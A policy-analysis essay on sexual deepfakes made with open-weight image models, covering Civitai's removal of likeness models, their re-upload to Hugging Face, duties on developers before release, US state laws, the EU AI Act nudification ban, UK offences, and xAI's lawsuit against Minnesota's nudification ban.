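For *Deepfakes on Demand*, researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute collected the records of every model on Civitai that its uploader had tagged "Celebrity", up to December 2024. They found 34,439 models with 14,908,183 downloads, an average of about 430 each. Four in five were LoRA files. The 100 most popular models accounted for nearly a tenth of downloads, and 97 of them depicted individual women. Not everyone depicted was famous. Uploaders had added Instagram tags to more than 1,000 of the models, one of which depicted someone with fewer than 10,000 followers.

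The researchers then searched Civitai and Hugging Face for variants of two popular families of open-weight models, Stable Diffusion and Flux, and dropped those that hardly anyone used. They read the names and descriptions of the remaining 15,349 and judged that roughly 2,080 were meant to depict a real person. Of those, 96% depicted women, and fewer than 200 were on Hugging Face.

These figures count models that can depict a real person, and some people may have used them only for innocent portraits. For ethical reasons, the researchers did not run the models and instead inferred each one's purpose from its labels. Uploaders had tagged 14.5% of the celebrity models "sexy" but only 0.1% "nsfw". Civitai already banned sexual images of real people, so uploaders had a reason to leave out the "nsfw" tag.

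Download totals are also an uncertain measure of how much people use the files. One person may download a file and never open it, while another makes thousands of pictures with it. The study also could not count files that people shared privately.

### Civitai's ban and the re-uploads

Before May 2025, Civitai banned sexual images of real people from its pages, but the ban did not clearly cover the models that could make them. An add-on for generating a real person's likeness could therefore stay on the site if its sample pictures were not sexual.

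Under pressure from payment companies, Civitai first stopped people from earning money on content that depicted real people and made such content harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. The site later lost its card processor and told users that card payments would pause from 23 May, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*.

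On 22 May, Civitai announced in a *Policy Update* (2025) that it was removing all models and images of real people, famous or private, however innocent the picture. The company said the removal was required to continue its talks with "specialist payment partners" and had to be finished within the week.

Civitai also cited the TAKE IT DOWN Act and the EU's AI Act, according to 404 Media. Neither seems to have required anything so broad. The American law's removal duty applies to intimate images and would not take effect for another year, and the European rules on synthetic media were then mainly about labelling. The payment companies' deadline explains the timing better, although the new laws may have made those companies more nervous.

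Civitai deleted at least 50,000 likeness models, according to data from Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic of the University of Zurich reported in 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Before the deletion, uploaders had a short period to retrieve their files, and hundreds of people joined a Discord channel to save as many as they could. By July 2025 they had put more than 5,000 on Hugging Face. Others turned to Tensor.Art, which soon restricted models of celebrities, again because of payment companies, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*.

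About a tenth of the deleted models reappeared on Hugging Face within two months. The ban worked better than one might expect, given that it was announced in advance and anyone could have copied the files. But people probably saved the most popular models first, and an unknown number of the other 45,000 remain on private computers.

The re-uploaded files had generic names, so a search for an actress's name on Hugging Face would not find them. The 404 Media reporter traced them using Wagner and Cetinic's list, which included an exact hash of each deleted file. Even a slight change to a file completely changes its exact hash, so exact hashes are much easier to evade than perceptual hashes. But these files were unaltered copies, so Hugging Face could presumably have compared the same hashes with its own library.

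### What Hugging Face did

Hugging Face hosts AI models of every kind and has attracted more than 18 million users since 2016. Its rules forbid sexual content made without the explicit consent of the people shown. Outsiders disagree about whether the rules also forbid a model that reproduces a real person's likeness but has no stated sexual purpose. *Deepfakes on Demand* cites a clause against publishing content without the consent of "the people represented" and concludes that all such models probably break it. 404 Media found nothing that explicitly banned them, and pointed out that two of the re-uploaded models depicted Vladimir Putin, whom people might reasonably want to mock.

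The company did not answer 404 Media's questions. A week later, the AI news site Transformer published *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, which described a model built to make sexual images of an actress whose likeness looked teenage. The model broke the rules under any interpretation. A Hugging Face spokesperson replied that the company's team was "always working on identifying" such content and asked people to report it. Transformer sent the company links to the models it had found. Hugging Face removed only some of them and did not close the uploaders' accounts.

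When the same outlet looked again in June 2026, the model of the teenage-looking actress was gone, but most of the uploaders still had accounts. Another user was offering more than a dozen add-ons for making fake nudes of political figures, including Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, according to Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official*. Gfycat had similarly deleted the particular clips that a journalist sent it in 2018.

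Hugging Face also offers Spaces, web pages where visitors can use a model in their browser without downloading anything. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) tested the models behind nine leading image-editing Spaces with a picture of an invented woman. Seven undressed her after one plainly worded request. AI Forensics also reviewed nearly 500 Spaces and found evidence that 3% checked the finished pictures. None checked the requests or the uploaded photographs, according to a letter to Hugging Face from Senator Maggie Hassan, the senior minority-party member of the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026).

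AI Forensics set up its own Spaces, without advertising them for sexual use, to learn what visitors wanted. Of the requests it received, 73% were sexual, and 83% of the sexual requests sought to undress or otherwise sexualise a person. These shares come from a few test pages and shouldn't be applied to Hugging Face as a whole, but they suggest that anyone who opens an unmoderated image editor to the public should expect this use.

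When someone uses a Hugging Face Space to alter a person's photograph, that person has less to report than the subject of a likeness add-on, because the editing model works from a single uploaded picture and no file on the site has the person's name on it. Hassan asked Hugging Face how such a person could notify the company, and requested an answer by 20 August 2026.

Hugging Face acknowledged a "gap" in some developers' safeguards, but reportedly said it could not technically filter requests or scan results across the whole platform. In August AI Forensics built a prototype that automatically tests whether a Space will produce intimate images of a person. Hugging Face could use such a test without reading anybody's requests. It would have to repeat the test whenever a Space's owner changed the tool, but this would be much less work than checking every picture.

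The report also prompted France's high commissioner for children to refer the matter to the European Commission, the police reporting service Pharos and the media regulator Arcom (Loupia, 2026, *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*). On 3 September the chipmaker Nvidia announced that it would buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion and keep it an open platform (Taha, 2026, *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face in $12.93 billion deal*). Nvidia could easily pay for more moderation.

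Civitai's announcement of its ban was still online in May 2026. Medeiros and colleagues treat the ban as evidence that a hosting site can act effectively.

### Images, add-ons and base models

A takedown can target an image, an add-on made to depict one person, or a base model, and the effect differs for each.

| What the site deletes | What this prevents | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| An image | New viewers finding it on that site | Saved copies, and the means of making another |
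| A likeness add-on | New downloads of a ready-made likeness | Downloaded copies, pictures already made, and the photographs needed to train a new add-on |
| A base model | New downloads from that site for any purpose, lawful or not | Every downloaded copy and every variant built on it |

Deleting an add-on can do more good than deleting a picture, because each person who downloads the add-on can make any number of pictures. Deletion works best early, because neither the site nor the woman depicted can delete copies that people have already downloaded. The Civitai models had been downloaded an average of 430 times each. At that average, hundreds of copies may exist by the time she learns of the file.

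People can also keep exchanging add-ons elsewhere. Medeiros and colleagues found 156 add-ons for 141 famous women on one 4chan board between June and November 2025. That is far fewer than the 50,000 that Civitai deleted, but the researchers looked at a single board and say that their methods undercount. Someone who wants a likeness that is no longer easy to find has to know where to ask or train a new add-on, which will put off some people. It won't put off a man who trains an add-on on his former girlfriend's photographs and never uploads it, because no website has anything to remove.

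Even the publisher of a base model has little power over its use after release. In July 2025, almost three years after releasing Stable Diffusion, Stability AI tightened its terms to prohibit people from generating sexually explicit content with its models. The change affected businesses that needed to stay on good terms with the company. Civitai withdrew Stability AI's core models from its own image generator the day before the new terms took effect, according to its *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025). A person running Stable Diffusion at home could ignore the change, and Kamachee and colleagues call usage terms "effectively unenforceable" for open-weight models.

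Hosting sites could still make an old base model harder to get. Early in 2025, people and automated systems were downloading Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. But deleting it would also have cut off people who used it for advertising, animation or research. About 86% of the 15,349 variants the Oxford researchers examined were not obviously meant to depict a real person. Removing an add-on made to depict one named woman would block far fewer lawful uses.

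### Duties before release

Kamachee and colleagues argue that a model's developer has to act before release, because nobody can recall a published model. They want developers of realistic video models to filter sexual material out of the training data and build in safeguards that are hard to remove, and they criticise Stability AI for not reporting any tests for sexual deepfakes before it released Stable Diffusion. The company supplied a filter for sexual images, but people who downloaded the model could turn it off. The model's training data included pornography and some child sexual abuse material.

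To see whether developers' choices affect misuse, Kamachee and colleagues compared ten popular families of open-weight video models in October 2025. They searched Civitai and an archive of its models for variants of each family. Wan 2.x, published by the Chinese company Alibaba, accounted for 62% of the sexual variants and 41% of the others. Mochi 1 accounted for under 1% of the sexual variants and 14% of the others.

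Misuse is clearly concentrated in a few models, which makes duties on their publishers look practical. The comparison between Wan and Mochi is weaker evidence of what causes that concentration. Search results are a rough measure of misuse, and sexual variants need not depict real people. Users may also have preferred Wan because it makes better videos, so a developer who copied Mochi's safeguards might not see as few sexual variants.

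Opponents of such duties worry that they would hinder lawful work. Nvidia says that in July 2026 it joined more than 200 companies and organisations in signing an open letter called "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". The letter concerned open models in general, and Nvidia has a commercial interest in them as a seller of chips and the prospective owner of Hugging Face. The worry is still reasonable, because filtering can damage a model's ability to draw harmless things, as Creţu and colleagues found when they removed pictures of children. A large company can also afford to test a model more easily than a university group can.

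Filtering may also fail to stop a determined user. Fine-tuning can enable a model to generate nudity as well as a particular person's face, and *Deepfakes on Demand* acknowledges that this makes it difficult for open-model developers to prevent deepfakes completely. Kamachee and colleagues concede that no defence is perfect, but they expect the extra work of getting around one to reduce misuse.

The history of Flux suggests that safeguards in new models can protect people even though unfiltered models are already on users' computers, because many users want something better. When Flux's developer released it in August 2024, uploads of celebrity models to Civitai jumped, and by December 44% of new Flux add-ons there depicted real people. Users evidently moved to a better model when they could. If the developer had built Flux to block this use, some would have stayed with Stable Diffusion and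 made less convincing fakes.

A safeguard is therefore worth most in the first open-weight model that can do something new, such as turn one photograph into a realistic video, because users have no older model without the safeguard to use instead. Wan and its rivals have already passed that point for short videos. A duty to include safeguards would also have to cover nearly every publisher of a leading model, since a single release without them gives users everywhere an alternative. But an American or European law may be hard to enforce against a developer in China.

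These objections apply mainly to a duty to make a model incapable of producing sexual deepfakes, which no developer could meet. They are weaker against requiring developers to check training data for known abuse images, test the model with pictures of invented adults before release, and publish the results. Those steps would barely affect a model's lawful uses, and a hosting site could read the results before deciding whether to offer the model in a public image editor.

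## Laws that forbid making the images or supplying the tool

Several new laws on sexual deepfakes apply at an earlier stage than a takedown. Some make it a crime to create such an image, even if nobody else ever sees it. Others forbid companies to supply tools that make the images, or require them to have safeguards. A duty to test a model before release also applies early, before anyone has used the model to harm someone.

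In February 2026, three women told a Minnesota House committee that a man they trusted had made fake pornographic images of them. One said he had used a family photograph from her private Facebook account and had done the same to more than 80 other women. She did not know where the images were, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), so she could not tell a platform what to remove.

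### State laws on AI tools

Ding and colleagues read 63 laws on sexual deepfakes that 44 American states had enacted by early May 2026. Most punish the people who make, request or share the images. Only five explicitly target technology companies, and two of those deal with platforms. California requires social media companies to give users a way to report the images, and New York lets victims ask a court to order a website to remove them.

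The other three laws deal with the tools. Tennessee makes it an offence to knowingly possess, distribute or produce technology "designed for the purpose of creating" the prohibited material. A prosecutor therefore has to prove what the tool was designed for. Some nudification services make this easy through their advertising. An anti-violence organisation told Minnesota lawmakers that such services use slogans like "Undress Any Girl You Want". A general-purpose chatbot would probably fall outside a law like Tennessee's, even if its users made many deepfakes, because its developer designed it for other things.

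Arkansas's attorney general can sue the provider or developer of image generation technology that someone has used to make a deepfake, unless the company had "reasonable safeguards in place". The law can apply to a general-purpose chatbot. But Ding and colleagues point out that it might not cover an app built for nudification until somebody uses it, whereas Tennessee could act as soon as the app exists.

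Texas makes it a crime for an individual to create a sexual deepfake without consent, but exempts providers and developers of publicly accessible AI software. That leaves the user as the main defendant, who is most clearly at fault but can be hard to find. Minnesota lawmakers received testimony that more than half of victims do not know who targeted them.

### The EU ban

The European Union's ban covers both dedicated nudification services and general-purpose systems, but sets a different test for each. It is an amendment to the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, and has applied since 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). The European Parliament approved the amendment in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026). The same vote also delayed other parts of the AI Act, so it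 is a poor measure of support for the ban itself.

The amendment bans companies from selling, putting into service or using an AI system that makes realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's "intimate parts", or of that person in sexually explicit activities, without their consent. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material, regardless of consent. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) reproduces the main provisions.

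**Consent.** The person depicted must give consent that is "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit", and must give it for that particular generation or alteration. Posting a swimsuit photograph is not consent to a fake nude, and agreeing to one edited picture is not consent to a second. This standard protects people well, but an operator that does not check its customers' identities probably has no safe policy except to refuse all such images of real people.

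**Dedicated services.** A provider may not put a system on the EU market if the system's intended purpose is to make the prohibited material. A filter or warning would not make the system legal, because the safeguards test applies only to systems with other purposes.

**General-purpose systems.** For other systems, the ban applies if two conditions are both met:

- The prohibited material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of the system's design, training or features, and users can get it without significant technical modification.
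- The system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to reliably prevent that outcome and to correct misuse that the provider has observed or that others have reported.

A single deepfake that nobody can reproduce would therefore not be enough. Reuters got sexualised pictures from most of its requests to Grok. A result like that looks reproducible, so the next questions would be whether the pictures showed intimate parts and how good the safeguards were.

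The duty to correct reported misuse adapts notice and takedown to a generator. A provider that learns how people are making deepfakes has to fix the weakness rather than remove a file. The fix protects people who were not in the original pictures. The provisions Jarovsky quotes set no deadline equivalent to the 48-hour limit, so a provider and a regulator could disagree about how quickly the provider must act.

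They could also disagree about what "reliably prevent" means. Filters as good as those OpenAI reported for Sora 2 might be adequate for a small service but still let through many deepfakes on a very large one. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) lists safe prompt design and abuse-detection systems as examples of safeguards, but a company could have both and still block very little. The European Commission has published draft guidelines on the ban and is accepting comments until 8 January 2027.

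The ban's scope depends just as much on the meaning of "intimate parts". If a regulator decided that Grok's pictures of people in underwear or swimwear show neither intimate parts nor sexually explicit activities, the ban would not cover much of the episode that made it politically urgent.

The amendment counts an edit as manipulation only if it exposes more of someone's intimate parts or changes the nature of a sexual act. Using AI to brighten an existing nude photograph would therefore not make the software a banned system.

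Organisations that use a general-purpose system break the AI Act's ban only if they use it to make the prohibited material, so a design studio can keep using an image generator that strangers have abused. A man who makes a deepfake of a colleague for private purposes mostly falls outside the ban, because the Act does not treat private users as "deployers", its term for users with duties. A separate EU directive requires member states to criminalise such images by June 2027, but only when somebody makes them accessible to the public.

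National market surveillance authorities, the main enforcers, can fine a large company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could owe €700 million, while a nudification service with a turnover of €2 million could owe at most €140,000. The lower cap makes sense for an honest start-up that misjudged its safeguards, but it seems too generous to a business that exists to make sexual deepfakes. However, an order to leave the EU market would hurt such a business more than the fine.

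The ban is also unlikely to reach every open-weight model. The AI Act distinguishes between a model and an AI system, and a file of parameters with no interface is arguably only a model. A publisher could also argue that users have to modify the model before it will make the images. Many people use open-weight models by attaching a small ready-made file, so the guidelines need to clarify whether this counts as a "significant technical modification".

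Michael McNamara, who helped lead the legislation through the European Parliament, told Kitson that victims previously had to seek a remedy after discovering an image. "Now we are stopping it at source," he said. That is the ban's aim, but three days of enforcement are too few to show whether it works.

### The British offences

The UK has separate measures for the people who make the images and the companies that supply the tools. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it a crime in England and Wales, from February 2026, to intentionally create a sexual deepfake of an adult without consent. Prosecutors must show that the person depicted did not consent and that the maker did not reasonably believe otherwise. Asking someone else to make the image is also an offence, even if nobody makes it.

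Creation offences cover an image that stays on one person's phone, which takedown rules cannot reach, but the police have to learn that the image exists. A victim may find out only because the maker shows her the picture or a friend sees it, and by then the maker has often committed a sharing offence too. The creation offence is most useful when police find fakes while searching a device for another reason, or when they can trace a customer through a generator's records.

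In January 2026, during the controversy over Grok, the government said it would use the Crime and Policing Bill, then before Parliament, to also make it a crime to supply tools designed to create these images. Like Tennessee's law, the plan depended on the purpose of the tool. It would fit a nudification service well but would not obviously cover Grok, which xAI offers for many other uses.

### Minnesota's nudification ban

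Minnesota went further than the other states with HF 1606, which the governor signed on 7 May 2026. The law forbids anyone who owns or controls a website, app or other software from letting users "nudify" a picture with it, or from doing this for them. Across both chambers, 197 lawmakers voted for the bill and one against, according to *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026).

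To nudify means to alter or generate a picture so that it shows an intimate part of an identifiable person that the original did not show. The result must be "so realistic that a reasonable person would believe" that the body part belongs to that person. The law takes its definition of "intimate part" from Minnesota's sexual assault statute, which includes the buttocks and inner thigh. The law does not cover work that depends on substantial human skill, such as an artist's manual edit in Photoshop.

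Companies can owe up to $500,000 for each violation, and victims can sue for damages. The law applies even if the person depicted wanted the picture, and a company has no defence if its safeguards were good but failed.

The lack of this defence could cost a company a lot of money. In the earlier screening example, a filter that caught 99% of abusive requests still let 100 through each day. If one resulting image a day fell under Minnesota's law, the maximum penalties would total $182.5 million a year. A court might impose far less, but the company would have good reason to switch off image editing in the state.

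xAI told the court it would suspend features for Minnesota users because it feared fines, according to MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026). eWeek's *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok* warns that users in different states may increasingly get different versions of the same product. Suspending features in Minnesota only partly protects a woman who lives there, because somebody in Wisconsin could still upload her photograph.

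### The free-speech dispute

xAI sued Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, on 27 July, days before the law took effect. The US Justice Department filed in support of the company, as reported by Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*.

The case depends on the First Amendment's protection of speech. If a law restricts speech because of its content, courts apply strict scrutiny, which requires the state to show that it chose the least restrictive way to achieve a compelling interest. A content-neutral law faces an easier test, under which it must not burden substantially more speech than necessary.

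xAI accepts that Minnesota may protect people from the sharing of fake nudes without consent. It argues that the ban restricts speech because of what a picture shows, and covers far more than it needs to. Fortune (2026) reported two of its main complaints. The law covers images that the person depicted agreed to or even made, and its definition of intimate parts includes areas of the body that people routinely show in public. The company also says the law lacks exceptions for political, artistic, educational and medical images. One of its examples is a satirical picture of a male politician as a shirtless strongman.

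xAI's other main objection is to strict liability, under which a company can owe a penalty even if it did not know about an image and was not careless. xAI says this would deter even companies that forbid nudification and enforce their rules. The US Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in *Smith v. California* (1959), when it struck down a law that held booksellers liable for obscene books even if they did not know what the books contained. The court reasoned that sellers would stock only books they had inspected, so the public would lose access to lawful books too. The operator of an image generator could likewise respond to Minnesota's law by blocking anything that resembled a forbidden picture.

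But an operator can use software to screen each picture before delivering it, whereas a bookseller can't read every book. The operator's own model also makes the picture. Kosseff (2026), in *Musk’s Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI’s First Amendment*, thinks the appeal may settle what state of mind an AI company must have before a state can hold it liable.

Minnesota replies that it is regulating a tool. In its court filing, the Minnesota Attorney General's Office notes that xAI itself calls Grok Imagine, its image generator, a tool and a product, and that the company says it can switch off particular editing features. The office also cites court decisions that let governments restrict software for breaking copy protection and computer code for printing guns, because those courts were concerned with what the software did.

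This comparison is not entirely convincing, because software that breaks copy protection does the same thing whatever film is on the disc, whereas deciding whether Grok has broken Minnesota's law requires looking at what the finished picture shows. That makes the law look like a rule about content.

The state has a better argument about scale. xAI has asked the court to strike down the whole law before Minnesota has enforced it, so it must show that the law's unconstitutional uses are substantial compared with its lawful ones. Sexual images of real children have no First Amendment protection, and xAI told the court that it had made more than 70,000 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in 2026 and had suspended 50,000 accounts. It gave no comparable figures for the protected images that the ban would block, although images that people have not yet made would be hard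 to count.

Minnesota also argues that existing laws come too late. Someone must find an image before it can be taken down, and prosecutors need an offender they can identify and reach. The attorney general's office compares relying on these laws to putting out buckets in a flooding room instead of stopping the leak. It adds that making the picture harms the person depicted, even if only the customer sees it. xAI says the state's interest is different when nobody shares the picture.

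On consent, Minnesota says that an adult who wants a nude picture of herself can take one. That answers most cases, but a camera can't show a woman how she might look after breast reconstruction. On satire, the state says the realism requirement exempts parody because no reasonable person would mistake it for fact. But it also suggests using Photoshop to make the picture of the shirtless politician, which would be unnecessary if the law already exempted that picture.

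The state cites *State v. Casillas* (2020), in which Minnesota's highest court upheld a ban on sharing private sexual images. But that law applied only to people who knew, or should have known, that the person in the picture did not consent. The nudification ban has no such condition, and this seems to be its greatest weakness. The EU's version allows for both consent and reasonable safeguards. xAI could cite it as evidence that a less restrictive law is available, although Minnesota could answer that a safeguards defence would let more deepfakes through.

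In practice, Minnesota's ban would affect xAI less than the company's examples suggest. xAI's rules already prohibit users from "nudifying real persons", and it has sued people who allegedly did so. Minnesota argues that the company therefore can't claim to represent those users' interests. If xAI enforced its own rule perfectly, the ban would change little for its customers, except for pictures of body parts that the company does not consider nude. The main change would be that xAI would have to pay when its safeguards failed.

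### What the courts have decided

No court has yet ruled on whether Minnesota's law is constitutional. Each decision so far concerned whether the state could enforce the law while the case continued.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Decision | Reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 July | Federal district court | Refused a temporary restraining order | xAI waited nearly three months after the governor signed the law |
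| 4 September | Federal district court | Refused a preliminary injunction | Delay, no irreparable harm, and greater harm to the public if the law stopped |
| By 9 September | Federal district court | Refused an injunction during the appeal | The same |
| 2 October | Eighth Circuit Court of Appeals | Granted an injunction during the appeal | None |

A court considering a preliminary injunction weighs four things: whether the challenger is likely to win, whether it would suffer harm that money can't repair, how that harm compares with the harm to others, and the public interest. On 4 September, Judge Donovan Frank relied on the last three. He reasoned that xAI would have sued sooner if it had really feared irreparable harm. He also found that the balance "tips steeply in favor of the State".

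Frank called the constitutional issues "complex" and left them for later. AI Challenge Watch's case tracker, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, notes that he did not discuss xAI's likelihood of success, and MLex (2026) quotes him as saying he might still consider a permanent injunction. Minnesota therefore won this ruling, but Frank did not decide whether the state may ban these tools.

xAI appealed the same day. Frank then refused to suspend enforcement during the appeal, according to Miller (2026), in *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI ‘nudify’ law during appeal*. The Eighth Circuit granted that request on 2 October in a single sentence without reasons, as Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) reported.

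The October order gave no reasons, so citing it as a ruling on free speech is a guess. The judges may have doubted that the law is constitutional, since courts normally weigh the challenger's likelihood of success. But they may only have disagreed with Frank about the delay or the harm to xAI. In February the same court refused to halt Minnesota's law on political deepfakes because the challenger had waited 16 months to ask for an injunction, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). xAI waited less than three months.

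The order may also help only xAI, leaving the state free to enforce the law against other companies. xAI originally asked the court to bar enforcement "against xAI", according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* of 31 July, although news reports describe the whole law as on hold. The appeal was still pending in November, and the district court has put Minnesota's motion to dismiss the lawsuit on hold.

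### Who answers for what a generator makes

The Minnesota case is about whether a state can penalise a company. A victim who wants compensation may face another obstacle, Section 230, which protects American websites from many claims over what users post. Under it, nobody may treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of information provided by someone else. The protection does not cover information that the service is even partly responsible for creating or developing.

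A social network that hosts a deepfake made elsewhere fits the protected category easily, because a user provided the file. With a generator, the user provides a photograph of a clothed person and a written prompt, and the model produces the naked body. American courts often ask whether a service materially contributed to what makes the content unlawful, which in a sexual deepfake is usually the nudity that the model added.

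The company could reply that its model only carried out the instructions of a user who chose the victim, uploaded her picture and asked the model to undress her. Courts have protected websites whose neutral tools people used for unlawful purposes. This argument is stronger for a simple editing program than for a model that generates every detail of a body. A company that advertised a "spicy" mode would also have a harder time calling its tool neutral.

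Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, have both said that it does not protect AI-generated output. Supreme Court Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested the same during a hearing in 2023. These statements do not bind courts, and there seems to be no controlling decision on image generators. Still, the argument that Section 230 does not protect image generators is the stronger one, at least when the generator itself adds the nudity.

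Minnesota's free-speech argument could work against victims. The state argued that Grok is not speech by quoting *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software*, a 2019 appeals court decision that said tools for sharing other people's content "are not content in and of themselves". The website won that case under Section 230. If Grok only helps users create their own pictures, xAI looks more like a website protected by that law. A court could avoid the problem by deciding that software can contribute to an unlawful picture without expressing an idea of its own.

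Section 230 is not one of the grounds that AI Challenge Watch lists for xAI's lawsuit against Minnesota, which relies on the First Amendment. It is more likely to matter in the lawsuits that people depicted in Grok's images have brought. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office described several of these in August 2026:

- Five children brought a class action in a federal court in California, alleging that people used Grok Imagine to turn their photographs into sexual abuse images.
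- Two Arkansas families sued in a federal court there in July over images of their daughters, who are under 15.
- A British member of parliament who had criticised Musk sued over fake images that showed her drugged and about to be sexually assaulted.

The American cases were at an early stage in August, and their allegations are unproven. SpaceX, xAI's parent company, has set aside more than half a billion dollars for possible losses from these and other claims. The reserve shows investors that the financial risk is serious, but it is not an admission that the company will lose the deepfake cases.

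Victims may also be able to sue over a generator as a defective product. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a product liability claim to proceed against Character Technologies, the company behind a chatbot app. A similar claim against xAI would focus on its decisions about design and safeguards, making it harder for the company to argue that the victim was blaming it for a user's speech. The victim would still have to show that better safeguards would have prevented the image, and the company holds most of the records that could prove this.

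### Remove, safeguard or never produce

Lawmakers can choose among three broad designs. The TAKE IT DOWN Act requires platforms to remove an image once notified. The EU requires general-purpose systems to have reasonable safeguards, and Arkansas has a simpler version of this rule. Minnesota forbids companies to let their tools produce the image at all.

| What happens | Remove on notice (TAKE IT DOWN Act) | Reasonable safeguards (EU) | Never produce (Minnesota, if enforceable) |
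|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot with good filters makes one deepfake, which the user keeps | Probably no duty | Probably no violation | Violation |
| The user posts it on a social network | The network must remove it within 48 hours of a valid request | The chatbot's provider must correct the weakness once someone reports it | The chatbot's operator is liable for having made it |
| A company knows of a gap in its filters and leaves it open | Probably no duty | Probably a violation | A violation whenever someone uses the gap to make a deepfake |
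| A woman asks for a realistic nude picture of herself | No duty | Lawful with her explicit consent | Violation |

Removal on notice is the easiest rule to enforce, because a regulator only has to check whether the company received a valid request and deleted the file in time. It also restricts lawful speech the least before anyone complains. But the victim has to find the image, and the company running the image generator has almost no reason to prevent more from being made.

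A rule that a tool must never produce these images gives its operator the strongest incentive to prevent them, and a victim doesn't have to prove that the filters were poor. But the company can't comply perfectly while offering photo editing. If the penalty for each failure is the same however careful the company was, it still benefits from reducing failures, but its safest response is to withdraw the feature altogether. A large company can do this in one state, while a small one whose only product is a photo editor might have to close or block visitors from Minnesota.

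A requirement for reasonable safeguards suits a general-purpose system better, because the company can keep lawful uses if it does enough to prevent abuse. But somebody has to decide what is enough, and a regulator needs access to test results and records of blocked requests, as well as some way to repeat the company's tests. A victim may also have no claim against a company that met the standard, even though its model made the picture. Lawmakers could require the company to compensate her without treating it as having broken the law.

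The EU was probably right to use different rules for different businesses. A flat ban makes sense for nudification services because the public loses nothing of value if they stop producing these images. Extending that ban to every image editor would require much stronger evidence that safeguards can't work. Removal on notice is still necessary under either rule, because fining a generator's provider does not delete pictures that users have already posted.

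## Whether the approach carries over to other harmful outputs

Every rule described so far deals with sexual images. General-purpose models can also accuse a real person of an invented crime, reproduce a copyrighted novel, explain how to make a poison or imitate a relative's voice. Takedown procedures rely on certain features of sexual deepfakes posted on public sites, and they are likely to help with another harmful output only if it shares those features.

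### What makes takedown workable

A sexual deepfake on a public site shows an identifiable person who has a strong reason to complain, and the platform can delete it from a single web address. The moderator mainly needs to know whether that person consented, and the public loses little if the image is removed. The harm grows as more people see the image, so removing it on the second day still does some good.

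*Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition* (2024) finds that copyright takedown depends on similar conditions: infringement happens in public, the evidence is fairly objective, and a host can remove a file cheaply. The paper concludes that a compulsory notice procedure would not suit chatbots, because most conversations are private, people disagree about which answers are harmful, and retraining a model is expensive. But this conclusion treats all harmful answers as one category, and some fit the procedure much better than others.

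| Output | Victim who can complain | Item at a public address | Test that needs little context | Little lawful value lost | Harm grows with circulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual deepfake on a public site | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| False statement about a person | Yes, if they learn of it | Seldom | No, someone has to establish the truth | Partly, since true accusations matter | Yes |
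| Copy of a protected work | Yes | Seldom | Mostly | Partly, since some copying is lawful | Mostly |
| Instructions for serious crime | No | No | Sometimes | No | No, one reader can be enough |
| Harmful advice in a private conversation | Seldom in time | No | No | No | No |
| Impersonation for fraud | Yes, but often too late | Adverts yes, phone calls no | Mostly | Yes | Partly |

The takedown procedure began with copyright, and copies of protected works are the closest parallel to sexual deepfakes. A publisher can recognise its own novel and usually has lawyers who can complain. The operator can also compare an answer with a stored copy of the book before delivering it, so matching should work better here than it does for a new deepfake. But the publisher can't see customers' conversations, and a passage that is lawful in a review may be unlawful as part of a free copy of the book. In a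 useful notice, the publisher would therefore identify the book and ask the operator to block long extracts from it for all users.

Fraudsters can impersonate people in public or in private. If an advert shows a fake finance minister recommending an investment, the real minister can report it to the site that displays it. But if a fraudster clones a woman's voice and phones her father to ask for money, he will probably have sent it before he reaches his daughter. Both would be willing to complain, but the call may have left no recording to delete. A report could still help the voice service find the fraudster's account and close it.

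When a chatbot gives harmful advice, the victim is usually the user, who may follow the advice because he doesn't recognise it as harmful. An answer about fasting may be reasonable for one person but dangerous for someone with an eating disorder, so a reviewer would have to read the conversation and know something about the user. Deleting the answer after he has acted on it is too late to help him. *Regulating Chatbot Output* suggests that a sufficiently critical user may come to no harm from misleading output. That offers little reassurance about the people most at risk, such as someone in a crisis who has come to trust the chatbot.

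### Instructions for serious crime

Suppose a chatbot gives one customer working instructions for a poison. The people he might poison don't know about the conversation, and he has no reason to report it. The answer has no public web address. He can do all the harm without showing the instructions to anyone else, so even a one-hour takedown deadline would be too long.

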